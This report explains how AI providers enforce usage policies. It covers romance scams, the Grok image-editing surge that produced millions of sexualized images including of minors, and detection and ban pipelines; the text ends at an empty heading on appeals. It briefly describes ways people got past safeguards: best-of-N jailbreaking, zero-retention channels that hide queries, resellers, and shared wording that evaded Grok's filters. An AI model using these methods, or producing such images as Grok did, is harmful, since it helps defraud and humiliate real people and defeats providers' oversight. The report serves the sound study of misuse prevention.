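# Sociotechnical harms and the enforcement of usage rules for deployed AI models

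## What misuse of a deployed AI model is and who can act on it

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use. Most people encounter these models as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which generate replies to typed messages. Some people use them to defraud, harass or spy on others, or to plan violence. The conversations themselves also harm some people. Researchers call such harm sociotechnical because a technical system produces it together with its users and the institutions around it. In a romance scam, for example, a chatbot may write the love letter, but the victim loses money only after someone sends it, a messaging service delivers it and a bank makes the payment.

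In this report, the provider is the company that runs a model as a service and can see or cut off its use. The usage policy is the provider's published list of what people may not do with its models. Misuse is any use that breaks that policy or the law, whether or not it causes harm. The enforcement pipeline is the sequence of rule, detection, review, action and possible appeal.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of the rules for large general-purpose models, explains that these policies list forbidden kinds of content and authorize the developer to punish users who generate it, for instance by capping their queries or banning their accounts. The lists run well beyond criminal law, so a good deal of misuse is legal. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid fraud and weapons development, but also academic dishonesty and political campaigning.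 Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats.

A company may also permit one account to do something that would be misuse from another. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for selected partners, and Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser safeguards. Any count of "misuse" is therefore a count of violations of one company's rules, as that company applied them.

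Providers have sometimes acted before a violation occurred. In its early years, OpenAI reviewed what developers planned to build, and in February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tweet generators. According to its policy changelog, on November 9, 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring instead. This shift from checking before use to checking afterward is why enforcement now depends so heavily on detecting violations.

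### An everyday case

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely operated from around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The operators invented dating profiles and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. Once a target trusted the persona, they steered the conversation to cryptocurrency or gold, and then to a deposit. The first lead came from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. It does not know how much money the victims lost. In their chats, the scammers mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

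Romance scams can be hard to detect without an outside tip because most of a scammer's messages are friendly. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders of scam operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, and managers took over only to extract money. A reader who sees only a message asking how somebody's day went can't tell whether it breaks a rule, because that depends on who sent it and why.

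The same researchers ran three content filters, of the kind companies offer developers, on 250 machine-written romance-scam dialogues. The filters correctly caught none, though one flagged a friendly remark about the target's awkwardness as harassment. The dialogues stopped before any request for money, and the filters judged each message separately. The result is strong evidence against message-by-message filtering, but much weaker evidence about a provider that can look at an account's whole history.

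### Misuse, harm to users and model failure

The romance scam is deliberate misuse because a person intends the harm and the model follows that person's instructions. The obvious response is to stop the person.

A user can come to harm without breaking any rule. For example, a lonely user talks to a chatbot every night, the model agrees with each darker thought, and after some weeks the user is in a worse state. The user has done nothing to justify a ban, and a ban might take away something they have come to rely on while leaving the model's behavior unchanged for everyone else.

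A model can also fail on its own. For example, a user asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to tidy a folder, and it deletes the company's records. Nobody wanted that and the error was not the user's, so the remedy lies mainly in how the developer trains and tests the model. Such failures belong to a different field. What follows covers deliberate misuse and harm to users who break no rule.

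Real cases do not always fit these distinctions. Anthropic's policy prohibits soliciting methods of suicide, so a suicidal person who asks for them is formally violating the policy but is also the person in danger. Anthropic has a separate protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, which suggests that the company does not regard them simply as rule-breakers. The same policy makes customers responsible for what their agents do, so a customer can be in violation because of an agent's mistake. Anthropic also notes that when a safeguard blocks a reply, this does not by itself mean that the user did anything wrong.

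### Four forms of access

How much a provider can do about a scammer depends on how the scammer reaches the model. There are four common routes. People can use the provider's own app. Software developers can connect their programs to the model through an application programming interface (API), which carries text to the model and returns its answer. Customers of another company can use a product that contains the model, often without knowing which model it is. Finally, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy of a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

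| Form of access | Who can see the conversation | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The provider | The provider, by blocking a reply or closing the account |
| API | The developer, and the provider within the limits of its data agreement | The provider, by blocking a reply or closing the developer's account |
| Another company's product | That company; the provider may see the text without knowing who wrote it | The company can remove one user; the provider can block replies or cut off the company |
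| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

A provider can see misuse most clearly in its own app. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam targeting Indonesian men, which the company named "Date Bait". The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. No messaging service would have seen this back-office work. The scammers also used the API to automate some of their flirting, and OpenAI banned one API customer along with the ChatGPT accounts.

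How much a provider can see of API traffic depends partly on its contract with the customer. Some business customers have "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not keep the text that passes through. A filter can still block a reply in transit, but an investigator cannot later compare a month of conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform used a zero-retention channel to hide what the researchers were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

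When a model is misused through another company's product, enforcement depends heavily on whether the offender is the company or its users. Anthropic found a China-based studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, while Claude supplied the conversation for many of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio was the offender and its users were the victims, so cutting off the studio targets the right party. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users that was sold as a tool for romance scams. In that case the users were the scammers. Claude was one of several models the bot offered, so users who lost access to Claude would still have had the others.

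Enforcement is harder when an honest company has one dishonest customer. The company may be the only party that can tell that customer from the rest, and the model provider's bluntest remedy, closing the company's account, would punish the company and all its customers. Anthropic's policy applies to the end users of products that other firms build on its models, but it does not require those firms to say which model they use, so people can be bound by Anthropic's rules without knowing they are using its model.

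Resellers also make it harder to tell who is using a model, because one account may serve many people. An account that Anthropic investigated over a grant application for poxvirus research turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. OpenAI now requires businesses to get prior approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, but not before building a model into an app. This restores a little of the advance checking that OpenAI gave up in 2022, but only for intermediaries.

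Account bans and refusals have limited effect when people can download a model's weights and run it themselves. A subscriber whom Anthropic believes to be a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which interrupted the design work but did not affect the platform, because the finished system ran on local models on its owner's premises. OpenAI reports a similar case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as part of a wider effort that used locally run models.

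Bans still have some value. Gressel and colleagues tested the safeguards of commercial providers because those companies host the most powerful models and scam syndicates were already using them. Criminals evidently see some advantage in the hosted services, and a ban removes that advantage for as long as it holds.

### How this differs from moderating social media

Social networks have removed posts and suspended accounts for two decades. AI providers have borrowed much of their vocabulary but use it in a different situation. On a social network, users write posts, other users see them, and some of those users complain.

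OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside automated detection among the company's sources of information, but most chatbot conversations are private, so the only user who sees a violation is usually the one committing it. The target of a romance scam is on WhatsApp or Telegram and has no reason to suspect that a chatbot drafted the messages. That person can report the profile to the messaging service and the payment to the bank, but would not think to complain to OpenAI. This helps explain why WhatsApp supplied the lead in the Poipet case and why an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot.

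This also limits what a provider can know about consequences. The provider has the drafts, but other companies have the records of what the scammer sent and what the victim paid. OpenAI acknowledges that its main evidence on the impact of "Date Bait" is what the scammers typed. If misuse required proof of harm, providers could rarely establish that misuse had occurred.

Unlike a social network, which carries other people's words, a chatbot provider runs the system that writes half of every chat. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law rests on safe harbor, the principle that a company is not liable for content its users upload. Applying that principle to a chatbot would treat the model's answers as someone else's content.

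Because the provider's model writes half the conversation, the provider can train it to refuse before any harmful text exists, which social networks can't do with their users. But this makes some of the rules invisible. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, an expert named Barata observes that not all of an AI chat's content policies are written rules, because developers implement some of them "at the technical level". A refusal habit learned in training is much harder for outsiders to inspect than a published rule, which they can read and dispute.

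The main European law in this area is the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. It requires online services to publish data on their moderation, and platforms such as social networks to hear complaints from users they have sanctioned. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a "very large online search engine", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks by January 2027. The label fits the part of ChatGPT that searches the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) treat it as an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself, but they see a case for making OpenAI assess that function's risks as a "related system". Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* likewise limits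 the company's DSA reports to certain features of Claude.ai. The figures published under the law may well exclude a scammer's private drafting session.

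## How design, users and institutions combine to produce harm

Programmers normally describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that this habit fails when the goal is a social one such as fairness. They were writing about software that advises judges and employers, but the five mistakes they described, which they called traps, are just as easy to make with a chatbot.

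### The five traps

Developers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system in which a social goal has to hold. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The developer may guarantee that the score treats racial groups alike, but a judge decides who goes to jail and can undo that guarantee by following the score only some of the time. The filters that missed every romance-scam dialogue had the same flaw, because they considered only a single message and left out what the scammer did next.

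A tool built for one setting may mislead or do harm in another, a problem known as the portability trap. For example, a nudity detector may work well on a website where people upload finished photographs. If a company puts the same detector in front of an image editor, it will miss a request to dress a classmate in a rabbit costume because the request involves no nudity, though the resulting image may humiliate her as much as a nude one would.

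Developers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a social concept as though a formula could capture it. People dispute what fairness means, and the answer depends on the context and on the procedure that led to a decision. Consent is similarly hard to formalize, because two pictures of a woman in underwear may look identical even though she agreed to only one of them, and nothing in the image files records which.

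The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes people's behavior. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent it. Chatbot users learn from one another, so a company that tests a model on last month's requests may miss how the launch will change what people ask for.

Finally, solutionism is the assumption that the remedy must be technical. A team that starts from its tool never considers whether it should have built the tool. If people use an image editor to make fake nude images of strangers, its maker can keep adding filters, but it can also block all edits to photographs of real people.

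### Kinds of harm and layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby and colleagues reviewed computing research and sorted harms into five categories. Representational harms demean or stereotype a social group. Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities, as a biased hiring tool does. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others, such as a speech recognizer that makes more errors with certain accents. Interpersonal harms are those that one person does to another through the technology, including harassment, stalking and invasions of privacy. Social-system harms affect a whole society, as when fabricated news erodes trust in elections.

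Most deliberate misuse of chatbots causes interpersonal harm, often along with financial loss. Shelby and colleagues found the most consensus and the deepest research on certain types of harm, such as representational and allocative harms. They suspected that researchers had not yet described the full range of other types.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes evaluating safety at three layers. Capability evaluation tests the model by itself, for example by checking how often it states falsehoods. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes, such as whether they believe the falsehoods. Systemic impact evaluation examines the system's effects on institutions and society, including effects that appear only once very many people use it.

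Later researchers have adopted the scheme largely unchanged. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for language models, states the scheme's main implication, which is that a capability test gives an early indication of harm but is not sufficient evidence that harm will occur in the real world. A model can also pass its capability tests and then do damage in a setting that nobody tested.

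### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. It has an app, a website and a public account on X, the social network formerly called Twitter and a sister company of xAI. Anyone can tag that account under a post, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, so a user could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to change it.

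A test at the capability layer would have checked whether Grok turns a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image on request. It did, and this was publicly known long before the scandal. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 article in which the technology news site 404 Media reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" on X. Virginia's attorney general, who is suing Musk's companies, alleges that weak safeguards were a choice. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that, according to the complaint, Grok's published standing instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or "girl" necessarily meant a minor.

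Websites that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so capability alone does not explain what followed. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and then post it somewhere else. Each step took effort, and the gap between making the image and posting it gave him time to stop. On X, the tool was already in the thread, and the photograph often was too. Grok published the result as its reply, so a single request both created the image and distributed it.

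That setting also shaped how people behaved, which belongs to the human interaction layer. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from that day through January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, a fourteenfold increase.

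Each successful request was public, so it also showed other users what worked. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected roughly 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of them requests to add or remove clothing in images of real women or minors without their consent. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on wording, and that some made their requests in replies to women's self-portraits. This is an example of the ripple effect trap. If the same model had been available only as a private chatbot, users would not have seen one another's discoveries there.

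Many requests were small edits. In a later sample, Fontana and colleagues found that 60% of the abusive conversations included a request to make clothing more revealing, and 42% included one to remove clothes or increase nudity. Users also asked for transparent fabric, a different pose or a costume copied from a second picture. A filter that looks for explicit words would miss many of these requests, because "shorten the skirt" seems like an ordinary instruction without the photograph and the earlier edits.

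At the systemic layer, the images were posted on a platform that was already bad at removing such images. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported test images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported as copyright violations. The same weakness affected real victims in January 2026. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in one sample were still accessible on January 15, and that some remained available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts.

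The DSA also requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X fell into the framing trap by assessing the social network without the chatbot it had built into it. Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

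### How many images

Several groups tried to measure the surge in sexualized images from Grok while it was happening. They agree that it was enormous, but they counted different things. The main groups were the *New York Times*, where Conger and colleagues work; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group that Musk sued in 2023 over earlier work on X; and AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared on January 5. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data six weeks later, after X had added restrictions.

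| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from January 1–7; two AI models labeled them and people checked a selection | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 random images from December 29 to January 8, with AI-assisted labeling | People in sexual poses, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
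| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image, February 19 to March 27 | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The first three results are closer than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, so very roughly 43% of images showed women in minimal attire, close to the *Times* figure of 41%. CCDH's share is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

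None of the three shows how many images were non-consensual. CCDH's definition would include a swimsuit picture that a woman requested of herself, or one of a person who does not exist. According to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the requests, or determined whether the people shown had consented.

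The best-known figure, 23,000 sexualized images of children, is the least certain. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH scaled its sample up to about 4.6 million images in total, so each sampled image represents about 230. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children, before allowing for mistakes in judging age or content. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that number is the central estimate, not a minimum.

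The figures don't show that X's restrictions caused the fall from 65% to 3%. CCDH counted any sexualized picture, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, a real person and a compliant answer. Fontana's team has no sample from before the restrictions and says it cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. It also lost 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, some perhaps because X had removed them as abusive.

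All these counts cover only what Grok posted publicly, and nobody outside the company can count what people made in Grok's separate app. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, linked that app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

### What the company and the regulators did

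X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to an early January statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk, by contrast, at first laughed at the images and praised the rise in X's user numbers, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

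On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and Conger and colleagues report that the volume of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped fulfilling requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and the limits did not apply to Grok's app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform.

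Governments opened cases quickly but have been slow to finish them. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers X but not xAI, because the law limits Ofcom's power over images that standalone chatbots create. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that British law treats an AI-generated image shared on a social network as user content, just like an image a person made.

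Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, lists the case as open. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate problem that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding, but has promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue.

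The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the DSA in early 2026, and on December 3 Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under state consumer protection laws, alleging that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). No court has ruled on either claim.

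A new ban under the European Union's AI Act took effect on December 2 (text reproduced in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It forbids anyone to sell, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers may still offer image tools if they build in adequate safeguards, which include safe prompt design and abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions were the best answer when regulators had yet to enforce the existing ones.

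### The dispute over "misuse"

Responding to the state lawsuits, the company said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse Grok's image tool, that it had promptly tightened protections, and that the people responsible should be prosecuted. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says the product worked as intended, arguing that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Fontana and colleagues make a similar but more measured criticism. They want regulators and platforms to treat the images as a recurring risk that comes from how the service works, rather than as unconnected violations by users.

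The critics worry that calling the images "misuse" presumes that users are the cause. The remedy is then to punish users, and nobody has to ask why the tool produced the images or why its replies were public.

There is also a serious argument for the company's position, which its statement hardly develops. A general-purpose editor has to be able to change clothes in pictures, because people want to see themselves in a wedding dress or a Halloween costume. No designer can foresee every harmful combination of photograph and instruction, and the software cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented. Two people can send the same request, one about herself and one about a neighbor, and only the second does anything wrong. On this view, the difference between use and abuse lies in the user's intent.

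The timing in January supports the critics. The number of images rose fourteenfold in a week after X's owner advertised a free editing tool on a network full of other people's photographs, then fell when X put the tool behind a paywall. The number of people willing to humiliate a stranger cannot have grown that much in a week. The evidence is imperfect because the count includes harmless pictures and public attention was also shifting, but "bad actors" is a poor explanation for such a sudden rise and fall.

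Events after the restrictions support the defenders' argument. When users could not get bikinis, they got leotards instead. In Fontana and colleagues' sample from February and March, 839 people, about 4% of everyone who requested an image, accounted for all 1,526 confirmed cases. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases. A platform could easily have closed those nine accounts, and doing so would have helped considerably.

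Bans would still have left much of the problem unsolved. In the same sample, 669 users appeared only once and accounted for 44% of the cases. Some of them probably made other requests that the researchers didn't capture. But when a request is a user's first offense, a ban comes after Grok has published the picture, so only a safeguard that acts before publication could have protected the target.

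The possibility of consent is a weaker argument here than it sounds against banning all sexualized edits of real people. Of the 1,526 requesters' messages, 57 presented the person in the picture as the requester, and the other 1,469 referred to somebody else. Wording is an imperfect guide to consent, because people can lie about who they are and a friend may have agreed. Still, a ban would have blocked well over a thousand pictures that probably weren't consensual, along with a few dozen that possibly were. A company could adopt the ban without determining consent in each case, provided it accepted refusing the 57.

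The defenders' argument is much stronger for harms such as romance scams, because a model that refused to write a scammer's friendly messages would have to refuse everyone's. With Grok, the harmful requests had a recognizable form, and refusing them would have blocked few legitimate ones. "Misuse" correctly describes what the users did, since they broke X's stated rules and in some cases the law, but it leaves out most of the reason there were millions of images.

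Better design would not have ended the abuse. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro of three forums where people make such images. The study found that a new American law had not suppressed the activity. The most determined abusers have other tools, but Grok was different because it combined a tool with a built-in audience.

### Whether so broad a framework can guide measurement

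If harm depends on the model, its users, the platform, the courts and social norms, an evaluator could measure almost anything and call the evaluation sociotechnical. Two teams might study the same chatbot in different contexts, reach opposite conclusions and have no way to settle which is right. A capability test is narrow, but another laboratory can repeat it.

Selbst and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They concede that designing for every social circumstance is "an overwhelming and impossible task", and that including every person and thing in the network would lose the benefits of abstraction. They propose only that designers draw the boundary around at least one technical element and at least one social one, and say clearly which elements are inside, so that nobody mistakes a limited guarantee for a general one.

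The Grok studies suggest that this advice works. CCDH analyzed individual images, so it could report only how many were sexualized. Fontana and colleagues analyzed conversations, each made up of the original post, the user's request and Grok's answer. They could therefore check whether a user had sought an intimate picture of a real person and whether Grok had complied, which is much closer to the harm that people care about.

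When the researchers labeled samples by hand, they agreed almost perfectly on whether a target looked feminine or masculine (0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement fell to 0.44 on whether the target was a private individual, a celebrity or another kind of public figure, and the AI model they used for the full count was right only 52% of the time. Their finding that 23% of targets were private individuals is therefore uncertain, and it bears directly on who needs protection. The objection has some force here, because a measurement tends to become less reliable the more it depends on social context.

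Researchers have measured little at the systemic layer. Fontana and colleagues did not study how the images spread after Grok posted them or what happened to the victims, and the image counts cannot show whether women stopped posting photographs of themselves. Lack of access to data is a bigger obstacle to finding out than the breadth of the framework. In late 2025 the same researchers asked X for data under the DSA's provision for independent research, and X refused. They collected their sample through ten accounts of their own, probably in breach of X's rules. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X also blocked research on such images by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems. Ofcom, by contrast, can compel X to hand over information that academics have to do without. In February it also announced a test of Grok on X with accounts under its own control, according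 to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

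## How providers detect and punish misuse, step by step

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish outlines of their enforcement processes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April statement about violence, briefly covers the steps from detection to appeal. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), from February, describes how the company detects violations on Claude.ai. Together with the companies' help pages and data terms, these documents are enough to reconstruct the design of the process. They are poor evidence of how well it works, because a company can describe careful review without disclosing details such as how many cases each reviewer closes in an hour.

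Suppose a ChatGPT user plans to phone people while posing as their bank's fraud department. On Monday he asks for a text message, in a bank's usual style, that warns of a suspicious payment. On Wednesday he opens a new chat and asks for a phone script in which an agent persuades a nervous customer to read out a one-time passcode. On Friday he asks for both in Spanish. OpenAI's usage policy clearly forbids fraud, but a bank employee preparing a course on phone scams might make the same requests.

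The first safeguard against him is the model itself, which its developers have trained to refuse some requests. It might well refuse to write the phone script, but it would probably write the text message, because that looks like ordinary customer service.

### Detection methods

Software separate from the model also checks the traffic. OpenAI lists hash matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models among its tools, and each suits a different kind of evidence.

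A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and copies of the same picture produce matching codes. The provider computes the code for an uploaded image and looks it up in a database of codes from known child sexual abuse images. This works well for images that investigators have already catalogued, but it cannot recognize new ones, including those newly generated by an AI model.

OpenAI therefore also uses a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, to flag unfamiliar images that may show abuse. In its European transparency report for 2024, OpenAI says it temporarily removes such an image until a human moderator reviews it. If the moderator finds it illegal, the company deletes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

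A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions lists from the Internet Watch Foundation. Anthropic and its search supplier also block addresses that lead to illegal material. Blocklists are cheap to run and predictable because they involve no interpretation, but they miss addresses that nobody has listed yet.

Neither method would catch the bank impersonator, who has uploaded no picture and mentioned no listed website. Catching him takes software that can interpret text. OpenAI's moderation classifier sorts text and images into categories of potential harm, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, and several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of violation. Some are general models that follow written instructions, and an engineer can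 change them by rewriting those instructions. Others have had extra training for the task, so changing them takes new examples and another round of training.

A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. If it receives the written policy along with the conversation, it can consider exceptions, such as a rule against fraud still allowing people to teach how fraud works. This takes more time and computing power than a simple classifier, so the obvious use is to recheck items that simpler detectors have flagged. OpenAI does not explain at which step it uses these models.

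The best evidence against the impersonator is the combination of requests he spread over three chats. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a more technical example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Hundreds of these in a row are plainly an attack, even though any one of them might look like a clumsy question. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that offenders coordinate across accounts and disguise threats as routine research. A provider can find such patterns only if somebody has kept the earlier messages.

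Some leads come from people. OpenAI's investigators search for particular kinds of abuse, including scams, and the company accepts reports from users and outsiders. An investigator who had seen other bank-impersonation schemes might find this man even if no classifier had flagged him.

### Triage and human review

A flag only means that an account needs a closer look. According to OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can find a violation, send the case for more detailed review, or dismiss it as harmless or low risk. In the imagined case, the reviewer would see the three requests together. A fourth chat, in which the man complains that his "clients" keep hanging up, would confirm a violation. A trainer's account might instead contain slides and a quiz, which would suggest harmless use.

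It is unclear how often a person reviews flagged content. OpenAI's April statement seems to imply that every flag reaches a reviewer, but its transparency page, updated a few days later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". According to the report for 2024, violations that could lead to someone losing an account "are typically a result of manual review". That report also describes software that counts each account's violations and sends warnings automatically. People probably decide most of the serious cases and software handles much of the rest, but none of the three documents gives the proportions.

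OpenAI describes two internal checks on its review process. Experts regularly assess the reviewers' work and retrain them when they find a pattern of mistakes, and human raters periodically check what the automated systems have flagged.

When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff next investigate it in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria. This review can lead to a police referral. The procedure is written mainly for violence, so someone impersonating a bank would be unlikely to get that far, though OpenAI has shared findings about organized scams with the authorities.

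### The range of actions

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the request, and the account stays open |
| Blocked output | A separate safeguard stops a request or reply |
| Warning | The provider tells the user that further violations may cost them the account |
| Feature limit | The user loses one function, such as sharing conversations by link |
| Suspension | The user or organization loses access, possibly only until a review |
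| Ban | The provider closes the account and may close the same person's other accounts |

OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record when choosing among these penalties. Someone who uploads child sexual abuse material can lose their account immediately, while lesser offenses usually lead to that only when repeated. Users can also build customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and publish them in a store. In some cases, an automated system may remove a GPT or block its owner from sharing it without human involvement.

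Providers can ban users who have done nothing harmful. Anthropic's help page on bans and warnings lists repeated violations of the usage policy as one reason for closing an account, and creating an account in a country where Anthropic offers no service as another.

Business customers raise a different problem because one account can carry the messages of thousands of people. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account pass a threshold, but does not specify whether that threshold is a number of violations or a share of traffic. A large, honest tutoring company will reach a fixed number sooner than a small one, but if the threshold is a share, one dangerous user can go unnoticed among 50,000 schoolchildren.

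Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, is more explicit about letting business customers respond. Its systems and staff analyze text and images for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a violation of its terms. Once Microsoft confirms that abuse has reached a threshold, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or terminate access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

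OpenAI, by contrast, aims to revoke access immediately when it finds a bannable offense. Both approaches make sense, because a sudden cutoff could break a hospital's software over one employee's misuse, while advance warning would give a scammer time to save scripts and open another account.

OpenAI would probably ban the bank impersonator. It may then close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. OpenAI does not explain how it recognizes that two accounts belong to the same person. This secrecy is reasonable, since a scammer who knew which details the company compared would change them, but it also makes it harder for people wrongly linked to an offender to show the mistake. Such measures don't always keep offenders out for long. The life-science reseller returned within days of Anthropic's ban.

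### Notice and appeal

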